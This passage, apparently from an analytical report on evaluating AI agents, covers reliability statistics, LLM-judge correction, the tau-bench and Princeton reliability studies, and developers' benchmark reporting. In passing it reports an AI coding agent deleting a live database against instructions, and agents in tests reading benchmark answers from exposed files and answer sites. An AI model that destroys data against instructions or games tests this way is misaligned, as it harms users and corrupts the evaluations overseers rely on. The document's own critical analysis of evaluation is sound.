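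The trials must also resemble the agent's real work. If the refund agent always mishandles orders with two payment cards and the suite contains no such orders, it could pass 3,000 trials and still fail every customer who pays that way. As Milletarì and Kundu note, more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. The agent's real work can also change after the test, for example when the shop starts selling subscriptions, and a new model or prompt creates an untested agent. A clean run is evidence about one version of the agent on one mix of tasks, so a shop that relies on it has to keep sampling live conversations.

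### Correcting for an imperfect judge

So far the calculations have assumed that the grader is always right. An LLM judge makes mistakes, and running it on more outputs won't remove their effect on the score. Suppose it passes 90% of good outputs and correctly fails 80% of bad ones. Call these rates $q_1$ and $q_0$. If the true share of good outputs is $\theta$, the judge will pass a share

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

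Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve this for the true share, using a correction that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If the judge passes 80% of outputs, the corrected score is 0.6/0.7, or about 86%. In a batch of 1,000, about 857 would be good, and the judge would pass 771 of them. It would also pass 29 of the 143 bad ones, for a total of 800.

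The correction can raise or lower a score, because this judge understates scores above 67% and overstates those below. An agent with a true score of 30% would appear to score 41%. The judge also shrinks differences between agents, so a real improvement of ten points would look like seven.

The team learns the judge's two rates by having people grade a sample of outputs that the judge has also graded. Among the outputs people call good, it counts how many the judge passed, and among the bad ones how many it failed. These rates are estimates from a limited sample, so they add their own uncertainty. If people label $m_1$ good outputs and $m_0$ bad ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

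$$\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\frac{\theta^2q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

Suppose the judge has graded 1,000 outputs and people have labelled another 200, of which 171 are good and 29 bad. The uncorrected 80% has a narrow interval, 2.5 points either way, but it is centred on the wrong number. The corrected 86% has an interval of about 7 points either way. Most of that width comes from having only 200 human labels, so having the judge grade a million outputs would barely reduce it.

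The 200 human labels alone would give a more precise estimate of the share of good outputs, about 86%, give or take 5 points. Lee and colleagues show that a corrected judge beats human grading with the same number of labels only if the judge is accurate enough. If the true score is 86%, by their formula, a judge equally good at recognising good and bad outputs would have to be right about 91% of the time to help. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena's human votes was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini met the requirement on an easier benchmark.

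Another method, PPI++, starts with the average human score and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's average scores on the full set and on the labelled sample. It gives the judge less weight when the judge is less informative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found in simulations that PPI++ performed better than the formula above when judges were weak. That formula divides by $q_0+q_1-1$, so if the two rates add up to 1.2, a one-point error in the judge's score becomes a five-point error in the corrected score.

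A team can save money by labelling outputs once and reusing the judge's rates for later versions, but only if the judge remains equally good at recognising both good and bad outputs. The share of good outputs can change without affecting the correction. But suppose the new version writes more confident replies, and the judge still passes 90% of its good outputs but now catches only 60% of its bad ones. If 80% of the new version's outputs are good, the judge will pass 72% correctly and 8% by mistake, for a total of 80%. Correcting that total with the old rates gives 86%, so the new version appears to be as good as the old one when it is actually six points worse.

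Fiedler found this kind of failure in real data. On biology questions, one judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen 2.5 than for Gemma 3. In one comparison, applying one model's rates to both made the more accurate model look worse, and the interval excluded the true value. Fiedler therefore advises measuring the judge's rates separately for each model before deciding whether to share them, which uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

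## Experiments on the reliability of agents

Statistics from repeated runs are useful only if the runs resemble an agent's real work. In τ-bench, introduced in 2024, Yao and colleagues repeated each simulated customer's request to test whether an agent that handled it correctly once would do so again. In later experiments, researchers have also reworded requests, made tools fail and asked agents how confident they were.

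### Repeated conversations in τ-bench

In the original experiments, GPT-4 played the customer, following an instruction that the agent could not see. In one instruction, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these things, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. Yao and colleagues revised each instruction after trial conversations until only one final state of the database could be correct. The grader also checks that the agent told the customer any figures she asked for.

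GPT-4 wrote the customer's messages and worded them differently in each trial, so repeating a task tested whether the agent reached the right result through slightly different conversations. GPT-4o, the best agent at the time, passed 61% of retail trials, but it passed fewer than 25% of the retail tasks in all eight trials. If it had had a 61% chance of passing every task, it would have passed only about 2% of them all eight times. It must therefore have handled some tasks correctly almost every time.

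Yao and colleagues also removed the written policy to see how much the agent depended on it. GPT-4o's pass rate fell only from 61% to 57% on retail tasks, but from 33% to 11% on airline tasks. Common sense was apparently enough for most of the retail tasks it could do. A shop with unusual refund rules could therefore learn little from the retail score about whether the agent could follow them.

Newer agents also do worse over several trials than in one. CAR-bench, a more recent benchmark, publishes both figures.

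| Model | Average pass rate | Passed in all three trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 68% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54% | 41% |

GPT-5.2 has the highest average score but ranks third when a task counts as passed only if all three trials succeed, although the gaps are small. Claude Opus 4.6's failures are concentrated in certain kinds of task. It passed 80% of the basic tasks in all three trials, but only 46% of those with ambiguous requests. A shop using the model could therefore send ambiguous requests to its staff.

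Progress on τ-bench's airline tasks is harder to judge because 24 of the 50 have known faults. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for these tasks, some answer keys require the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel. HAL, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, is a Princeton University project from October 2025 that runs agents in a shared evaluation harness and tracks their costs. GPT-4o passed 35% of airline trials in 2024. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page lists a score of 52% for that model on all 50 tasks, and HAL reports 68% on the 26 without known faults. These figures imply a pass rate of about a third on the faulty tasks, so faults in the tasks may have caused many of the model's apparent failures.

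### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions and twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. It draws on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers do not treat reliability as an average success rate. The paper sought a broader measure because repeating a task does not show whether an agent can handle different wording, whether it can detect its own errors, or how much damage it does when it fails.

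| Dimension | Metrics | What a good score would mean for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources | The same request gets the same decision, at a similar cost |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed environment, reworded prompts | The agent still succeeds if a lookup fails, a date format changes or the customer uses other words |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | The agent's stated confidence shows which refunds need checking |
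| Safety | Compliance, harm severity | The agent seldom breaks rules and does little damage when it does |

For outcome consistency, the tester runs each task several times and records the share of successes, $s$. The metric is the average over all tasks of

$$(2s-1)^2$$

A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The metric therefore measures whether results repeat, regardless of whether the agent succeeds. Two other metrics compare the actions in each pair of runs, one by how often the agent used each type of action and the other by the order of the actions. The resource metric falls as cost, time or the number of tool calls varies more.

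Each robustness metric is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its accuracy under normal conditions, capped at 1. If rewording the requests lowers accuracy from 80% to 72%, prompt robustness is 0.9.

Calibration measures whether an agent that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't tell the shop which refunds to check. The Brier score combines the two qualities. With a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0, the score is

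$$1-\text{average of }(\text{stated confidence}-\text{result})^2$$

An agent that reports 90% confidence loses 0.01 on a task it gets right and 0.81 on one it gets wrong.

The safety score multiplies the frequency of violations by their average severity:

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1-P(\text{violation})\times E[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}]$$

Severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high harm. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of this average because good scores on the other measures could hide a rare disaster.

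### Results for 15 models

The first version of the study, from February 2026, covered 14 models released over 18 months. Its experiments took 500 benchmark runs, according to *New Paper*, an accompanying blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

The researchers used the 26 airline tasks without known faults and the 165 questions of GAIA, a benchmark in which agents browse the web, read files and run code. People answer more than 90% of GAIA's questions correctly. Each agent attempted every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. GPT-4o reworded each task five times, with typing errors and abbreviations. In other runs, the researchers made tools fail or changed the names and formats of data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its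 confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also judged whether the agent had broken any rules and how serious the errors were.

Both versions found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Princeton HAL's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall reliability of 0.89 on τ-bench and 0.79 on GAIA. Most of the gap comes from consistency, which is 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. An agent can visit many different websites to answer a GAIA question, but it has only a few valid actions when handling a τ-bench airline request.

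Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but perform them in a different order. The order matters little for a refund agent if it verifies the customer before paying, but variation makes its work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do a task in more ways.

Most agents handled failed tools and changed data formats well, but their sensitivity to wording varied much more. Rewording greatly reduced the accuracy of several models on GAIA, while most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench.

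Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude. Discrimination also improved on τ-bench, but from a low level. When Rabanser and colleagues set aside the airline tasks on which an agent was least confident, most agents did no better on the remaining tasks than on a random selection. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and the gain was modest. A shop therefore couldn't rely on most of these agents to identify their incorrect refunds.

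Rabanser and colleagues argue that such tests could have given warning of several public failures, including one in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database after being told not to. This is plausible, but they did not run the tests on that agent.

### Errors in the first version

Four readers independently found a mistake in the February version's formula for outcome consistency. According to Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's current scores, the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, whether the agent had succeeded in one run out of five or in three. The final version uses the smoother formula above. The old scores still show the share of tasks on which every run had the same result. For example, GPT-5.2's score of 0.538 on the 26 airline tasks means that its five runs agreed on 14 of them.

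Scores under the new formula depend on the number of runs. An agent with an even chance of completing a task should score zero, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because five results can never split evenly and sometimes all agree by luck. Scores from experiments with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

The researchers also found that agents could access GAIA's answers. A file in a folder the agent could open contained the correct answer, the names of other folders revealed which benchmark it was, and some agents went directly to websites that hosted the answers. The researchers fixed these problems before producing the final results. The main finding held after both corrections, and the newest models again improved more in accuracy than in reliability. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

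### How much the scores depend on accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics to be independent of accuracy, but the overall reliability score has a correlation of about 0.92 with accuracy across the 15 agents on the tracker. The least accurate agent has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69, while the most reliable agent has an accuracy of 74.6% and a reliability of 0.87. The Brier score accounts for about three-quarters of this difference in reliability.

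The Brier score favours accurate agents even when their reported confidence does not help identify their mistakes. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so it appears more predictable whenever it becomes more accurate.

Outcome consistency can fall when an agent improves. An agent that always fails a task scores 1, while a better one that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04. Of the 15 agents, the one with 16.7% accuracy has the fifth-highest outcome consistency. A shop should therefore look at consistency together with accuracy, and check whether the consistent results are successes.

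The size of the gap between accuracy and reliability also depends on the scale. Even the worst agent has a reliability of 0.69, which leaves much less room for improvement than an accuracy of 16.7%. Compared with the least accurate agent, the most reliable agent's shortfall from a perfect score is 58% smaller in reliability and 70% smaller in accuracy. Measured this way, the gap is much smaller than the raw scores suggest.

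The separate metrics still add information. Two agents on the tracker have an accuracy of about 79%, but the first scores 0.87 for outcome consistency and 0.90 for robustness to rewording, while the second scores 0.81 and 0.85. A shop that wanted steady decisions would have a reason to prefer the first. The equal weights are less useful to such a shop, because the order and cost of an agent's actions together count twice as much as whether it reaches the same result. Under these weights, an agent that passes 28% of tasks ranks above one that passes 53%.

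Small samples add further uncertainty. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 79.5% on 26 airline tasks. Even with five runs of each task, the 95% confidence interval could extend by as much as 15 points either way.

### How hard the tests were

Some of the robustness scores may be high because the test was easy. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, but in the published pseudocode, the software around the tool retries a failed call up to three times before passing an error to the agent, and the chance of recovery rises from 30% to 70% across the retries. Only about 2% of calls would then return an error to the agent, so an agent that made ten calls would encounter no errors in about four out of five conversations.

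Rewording can also change how hard a task is. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One of GPT-4o's rewordings names Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the city. A lower score after rewording might mean that the new version is unclear.

The rare disasters that worried the researchers can have little effect on the safety score. An agent that does the most serious kind of harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic, and adds recoverability as a dimension for agents that act on outside systems. For the shop, recoverability would include whether staff can reverse a wrong refund.

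### Whether accuracy will make reliability irrelevant

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never failed would not need a separate measure of reliability, but argue that current agents are far from that point. In their post, they estimate that an agent working alone in high-stakes settings would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. At 99.9%, an agent handling a thousand refund requests a day for a shop would still fail about once a day, which might be acceptable if each failure cost $20.

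They also acknowledge that reliability may not be improving slowly, even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If it kept rising in a straight line, agents would reach a perfect score in about three years. They expect the rise to slow, because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. The experiments do not test this forecast about future models.

None of the 15 models is newer than May 2026, so the study can't show how reliable current models are. The results of a later model, Claude Opus 5, also varied from run to run on the simulated business tasks described earlier.

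### Harnesses, costs and longer tasks

The study used one harness for each benchmark, and another harness could have produced different results. A harness can also make an agent look better than it is. According to Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page, HAL removed one τ-bench agent from its leaderboard in December 2025 because the examples built into the agent's harness included tasks from the test. Readers can detect such problems only if they can see how a score was produced. Sierra, which created τ-bench, therefore links entries on its *τ-Bench leaderboard* to experiment data and code, and marks those that include full transcripts as verified.

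Agents with similar accuracy can differ widely in cost. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the two leading entries in mid-2026 scored 83.8% and 83.1%, a difference within the margin of error, but one cost $553 to run and the other $2,059. Another entry scored 79.3% for $134. This cheaper agent could be the best choice if a person checks the work anyway.

METR, the group that ran the trials of programmers' speed, measures how an agent's success rate changes with the length of a task. It records how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating those times to the agent's results. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance. Both horizons are measured in human working time, so they do not show how long the agent can run.

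If $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

A hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of four hours and $\beta=1$ has an 80% horizon of one hour, and the curve would put its 99% horizon at less than two and a half minutes. An agent can therefore have a long 50% horizon and still fail often on short tasks. The 99% figure is very uncertain, because it depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on a few failures on the easiest tasks. A horizon measured on software tasks is also weak evidence of how reliably an agent handles refunds, where the difficulty may come from the shop's policy or a confused customer rather than the length of the work.

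### A reliability test for the refund agent

In engineering, reliability traditionally means the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet suit general-purpose AI agents, because people can't list everything such an agent may face or agree on what counts as a failure. A shop's refund agent has a narrower job, so the traditional definition fits it much better.

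The shop should first fix and record the operating conditions, including the exact model, prompt, harness, tools and refund policy, and the languages and types of order the agent will handle. The results apply only under these conditions. The shop should also decide what counts as a failure, such as a wrong payment, a skipped identity check or a false statement to the customer.

The tasks should come from a random sample of recent refund requests. Rare but dangerous cases, such as someone trying to get a refund on another person's order, belong in a separate set with its own score. To show a failure rate below 1%, the shop needs about 300 unrelated tasks without a failure, as calculated earlier.

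Running each task five times shows whether an agent fails at it every time or only occasionally. A shop that uses an agent for refunds can have staff handle the kinds of orders the agent always gets wrong. But if the agent fails in one of five runs on ordinary orders, a person may need to approve every refund.

The shop then rewords the requests and makes the tools fail. An employee should check that each rewording keeps the facts and is no easier or harder than the original. The most important fault to test is a refund tool that makes the payment and then returns a timeout error, because an agent that retries without checking may pay the customer twice. The pseudocode in the Princeton study could not produce this case, since it returned an error only when the tool had not run.

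The agent's confidence is useful only if the shop asks for it before the refund goes out. Agents in the Princeton study reported theirs after the task ended. Suppose the agent would get 900 of 1,000 requests right, and the shop sends the 150 with the lowest confidence to staff. If those include 80 of the 100 failures, only 20 of the remaining 850 refunds (2.4%) will be wrong. If confidence is unrelated to whether the agent is right, about 85 (10%) will be wrong. A test of a few hundred requests can show which case is closer to the truth.

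Staff should grade each failure by harm, from a clumsy reply to the exposure of another customer's data, and note whether they could undo the harm. The shop should set a limit for each grade before it sees the results. It might accept minor faults in 2% of conversations but no exposure of personal data. With an average severity score, many polite replies would offset a serious breach.

The costs below assume 300 tasks, half an hour of expert time to prepare each one, and the 61 cents per conversation that Yao and colleagues paid in 2024 for the agent and simulated customer together. Current prices will differ, but people's time is likely to remain the larger expense.

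| Step | Main cost | Decision that can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the conditions | A few hours | None |
| Sample real requests | About 150 hours | Choosing a model, if a few dozen typical tasks separate the candidates |
| Run each task five times | About $915 | Choosing between models with very different scores |
| Reword requests and break tools | About $915 for five rewordings, plus days of engineering | Shipping a change that affects neither understanding nor tools |
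| Record confidence | One short extra model call per trial | Any decision, if staff will approve every refund |
| Grade failures by harm | Staff time for each failure | Drawing up a shortlist of models |
| Keep checking after launch | Staff time every week | Choosing a model |

Letting the agent issue refunds without approval requires all seven steps. After launch, staff should read a random sample of conversations and compare them with the payment records, since complaints will not reveal overpayments. A weekly sample of 50 conversations has a 92% chance of containing at least one failure if the failure rate is 5%, but only a 39% chance if it is 1%. The shop should therefore combine several weeks of samples before drawing conclusions about rare failures, and until then keep a low limit on the refunds the agent can issue alone. It should also repeat the tests after any change to the model,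 prompt or policy.

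## What developers have reported at each model release

A shop that replaces the model behind its refund agent has to repeat its reliability tests, and few shops can do that for every new model. Most will first narrow the choice using the announcement and system card that developers publish on release day. The announcement is a web page with a table of scores, demonstrations and praise from early customers. The system card is a longer document in which the developer reports its tests of the model, especially for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour.

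### From exam questions to paid work

The best-known result in OpenAI's March 2023 announcement of GPT-4 was a score around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. Anthropic's Claude 3 announcement, a year later, also relied heavily on exam-style questions, which are easy to grade with code.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, and reported three scores for it on the AIME mathematics contest. The model got 74% with one answer per problem, 83% using the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 answers. Anyone comparing o1 with a rival model had to know which method the rival's developer had used.

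In 2025, developers' main results were on programming benchmarks. The releases of Claude 4, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 all featured SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned in February 2026 because of faulty tasks and memorised answers. Developers have since added many long agent tasks to their results tables. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results for operating a desktop computer, moving databases to new systems and automating business tasks, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* includes results for paid freelance projects.

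| Release | A headline result | Harness, effort and trials | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 86.4% on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Model alone, shown five examples first | OpenAI |
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 50.4% on GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | Model alone, shown no examples | Anthropic |
| o1, September 2024 | 74% on AIME | Model alone, one answer per problem | OpenAI |
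| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified | No extended reasoning | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 72.5% on SWE-bench Verified | Tools for running commands and editing files; 79.4% when software picked the best of several attempts | Anthropic |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified | Extended reasoning; 477 of the 500 tasks | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Rating of 1501 on LMArena | Votes on single answers | LMArena's visitors |
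| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified | High effort, average of five trials | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games | OpenAI's preferred harness settings; best score at any effort | ARC Prize, which created the test |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 | "Xhigh" effort; trials not given beside the score | Not given beside the score |

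None of the developers' headline tables shows a confidence interval, though independent leaderboards sometimes do. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) gives an interval of 1,246 to 1,297 for Fable's rating of 1,271, which is based on 55 tasks in building 3D scenes. Sonnet 5.5's interval of 1,176 to 1,232 does not overlap with Fable's, so Fable's lead over it is unlikely to be due to chance.

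Developers also say little about reliability. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test, in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The announcement omits pass^4, the share of tasks solved in all four attempts, which could be as low as 60% if the attempts were independent.

Developers still report some exam-style benchmarks that no longer separate the best models. In OpenAI's table, six models score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond. The test has 198 questions, so sampling error alone is about 3 points either way.

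### Who grades the newer tests

OpenAI introduced *GDPval* in September 2025 to test models on work that people are paid to do. It covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation compare the model's document with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie.

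Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, did best in the first GDPval results, matching or beating the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025 OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2. The human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and an automatic grader built by OpenAI agreed with them 66% of the time. The test gives the model everything it needs at the start and accepts one finished document, whereas much office work consists of finding out what the client wants and revising the result. Neither OpenAI's table for Astra nor Anthropic's for Fable 5.2 includes GDPval.

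The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), from CAIS and Scale AI, tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural plans and computer games. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

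At almost the same time, the best model came close to human professionals on one test of paid work, and the best agent failed nearly every project on another. Both results could be right, because a score on "paid work" depends heavily on which work the test's creators choose. GDPval's tasks take an expert about seven hours on average and mostly end in documents, slides or spreadsheets. Many of the freelance projects take longer and require the agent to produce video, sound or 3D models that open and work properly.

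FrontierCode is a programming benchmark created by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. When they launched the first version in June, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Introducing FrontierCode* that a benchmark should measure code quality because models had already shown they could write correct code. FrontierCode assesses whether a project's maintainer would merge a change, which METR's maintainers had previously judged by hand for patches that passed SWE-bench.

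According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each task gives the agent a copy of an open-source project and one issue to fix. The agent's patch is graded using tests it cannot see and a rubric written by maintainers. The rubric covers whether the change works, breaks anything else, is cleanly written, and follows the project's conventions. This takes much less work than asking a maintainer to read every patch, but a patch could satisfy the rubric and still contain something a maintainer would reject. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026, again to measure whether a maintainer would merge the change.

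Anthropic gives these scores for the two newest tests:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | 17.9% |

Of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 succeeded on 99, Opus 5.5 on 51 and Astra on 50. The best agent in October 2025 had succeeded on six. The 95% confidence interval for Fable 5.2 runs from about 35% to 48%, so its lead over the other two is far too large to be chance, but Opus 5.5 leads Astra by only one project, which could be chance.

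A client who gave Fable 5.2 similar projects would still have to reject or repair nearly three in five results. The score does not measure how long it takes to find the faulty ones, and for an animation or a building plan, that checking could be a large part of the work.

### How a model feels

In 2023 OpenAI said that GPT-4 might not feel very different from its predecessor in casual conversation and that the difference emerged on harder tasks. By contrast, when OpenAI announced GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it wrote that talking to the model "feels more natural" and praised its grasp of what people mean. GPT-4.5 scored 37% on AIME and 38% on SWE-bench Verified, while the small reasoning model o3-mini scored 87% and 61% respectively.

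OpenAI tried to measure the feeling with comparisons in which people preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on about 57% of everyday queries. This is a real advantage if the sample was large, but on the other 43% or so, people preferred the older model or had no preference. Google opened its Gemini 3 announcement with similar evidence, the model's first place in LMArena's public votes.

Later release announcements combine scores with impressions. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that its testers thought Opus 4.5 just "gets it". A year later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) opened with examples of the models' work, such as three working electronic devices they designed from scratch, and reported that testers thought the models communicated more clearly than earlier versions. Press coverage can bring this kind of evidence more attention, as in TechRadar's *‘It feels like working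 with another staff-level engineer’*.

OpenAI's announcement of Astra quotes a manager at the trading firm Jane Street, who said the model's code needed less revision before it was good enough to use. This is useful to buyers, and few rows in the table measure it. But developers choose whom to quote, and they are unlikely to quote a customer who tried the model and went back to the old one. The announcement also quotes Silas Alberti of Cognition, who describes how well Astra works in Devin and is one of FrontierCode's authors. FrontierCode's creator has business relationships with companies whose models the benchmark ranks, though this does not show that the benchmark is biased.

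Informal judgement also plays a part in system cards. Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger precautions once a model crosses certain thresholds of dangerous ability. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on that release's system card, describes decisions about whether a model has crossed a threshold as "ultimately" a "function of vibes". In Mowshowitz's account, the company collects a great deal of data, sees that the new model is somewhat more capable, and then decides. Mowshowitz thinks most of the decisions are good, but wants to know what score would have led to a different one.

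Some of the data are estimates. In one exercise in the card, teams used Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, to work on a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as they were in METR's first trial, so these figures are weak evidence of how much time the model saves. The graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

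### Scores from different releases

Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode when it came out in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. OpenAI's later table gives the same model 53.5% on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1. The two figures come from different tests, so the difference doesn't show that the model improved. Scores then fell with version 2.0, on which Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3% on the main part of version 1.1.

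Even a small change in the tasks can change how models rank. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, but it tested the model on only 477 of the 500 tasks because the other 23 did not run properly on its systems. The score on all 500 would have been about 71% if GPT-5 had failed those 23 and 76% if it had solved them. Claude Opus 4.1, released the same week, scored 74.5% on the full set, so readers could not tell from the two announcements which model was better.

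Developers also change the conditions of a test. For FrontierCode 1.1, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to follow the project's conventions, avoid needless complexity and write "clean, mergeable code", similar to an instruction in its Codex product. OpenAI says it did not tune this text for the test, and a Codex user would benefit from similar instructions. But the text closely matches what the rubric rewards, and OpenAI mentions it only for Astra. Astra scored 53.3% on the main part, about the same as Fable 5 (53.5%) and Opus 5 (53.4%). With only 100 tasks, each score could be off by as much as 10 points either way, so the results do not show which of the three is best.

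Limits on time and length also affect scores. In OpenAI's test of 20 recent browser vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 5.5% because many of its runs reached the 300-turn limit. It scored 11.5% at similar settings when it reached limits less often. Astra's 39.0% is clearly better than either score, but the improvement looks sevenfold in the table and might be less than fourfold.

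More reasoning effort usually raises both a model's score and the cost of achieving it. OpenAI reports the highest score a model achieved at any effort level, while Anthropic gives results at the highest available effort unless it notes otherwise. Choosing the best of several levels favours lucky results, much as choosing the best of several private variants did on LMArena. The resulting score may also reflect a setting that many customers won't use. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, lists medium as Astra's default. Developers can also misreport the setting. Two days after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 in June 2026, it corrected the effort level at which the model had done best in a simulated vending business from "max" to "high".

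With Anthropic's newest models, a reader may not know which model answered. Fable's safeguards pass many questions about biology and computer security to an older Claude model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how this affected independent testers of Fable 5. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Through Anthropic's API, the same questions produced a refusal. Testers had to choose between counting refusals as failures and letting Opus 4.8 answer those questions.

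A customer who will use Fable with its safeguards should want a score that includes them, while a researcher measuring the model's own ability should want one that leaves them out. OpenAI used different methods for different tests. On a set of health questions, it let Opus 5 answer when Fable 5.1 refused. On three science tests, it omitted Fable because the model refused most of the questions. For two other tests, the scores in its Fable columns come from Mythos.

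Developers also choose which rivals to include in their comparisons. In 2024, Anthropic compared Claude 3 with GPT-4's launch scores, and acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had since obtained higher scores from a newer version. The 2026 tables have many empty cells, but they include some results in which a rival scores higher. OpenAI reports 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Fable 5.1 on a broad exam, and Anthropic reports 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon on business workflows.

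Two developers can report different scores for the same model on the same test. OpenAI gives Astra 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, and Anthropic gives it 68.1%. Favouritism does not explain the gap, since Anthropic reported the higher score for its competitor's model. The harness, the effort level or ordinary variation between runs could each account for the 3.5 points. A lead of that size is therefore weak evidence for a buyer that one model is better, and comparing models within one table is more reliable than combining figures from two.

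### Retests by outsiders

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the agent must work out the rules and the goal. The score also depends on how few actions the agent takes. OpenAI reports 99.9% for Astra and explains in a footnote that its harness changed two settings to match real use better.

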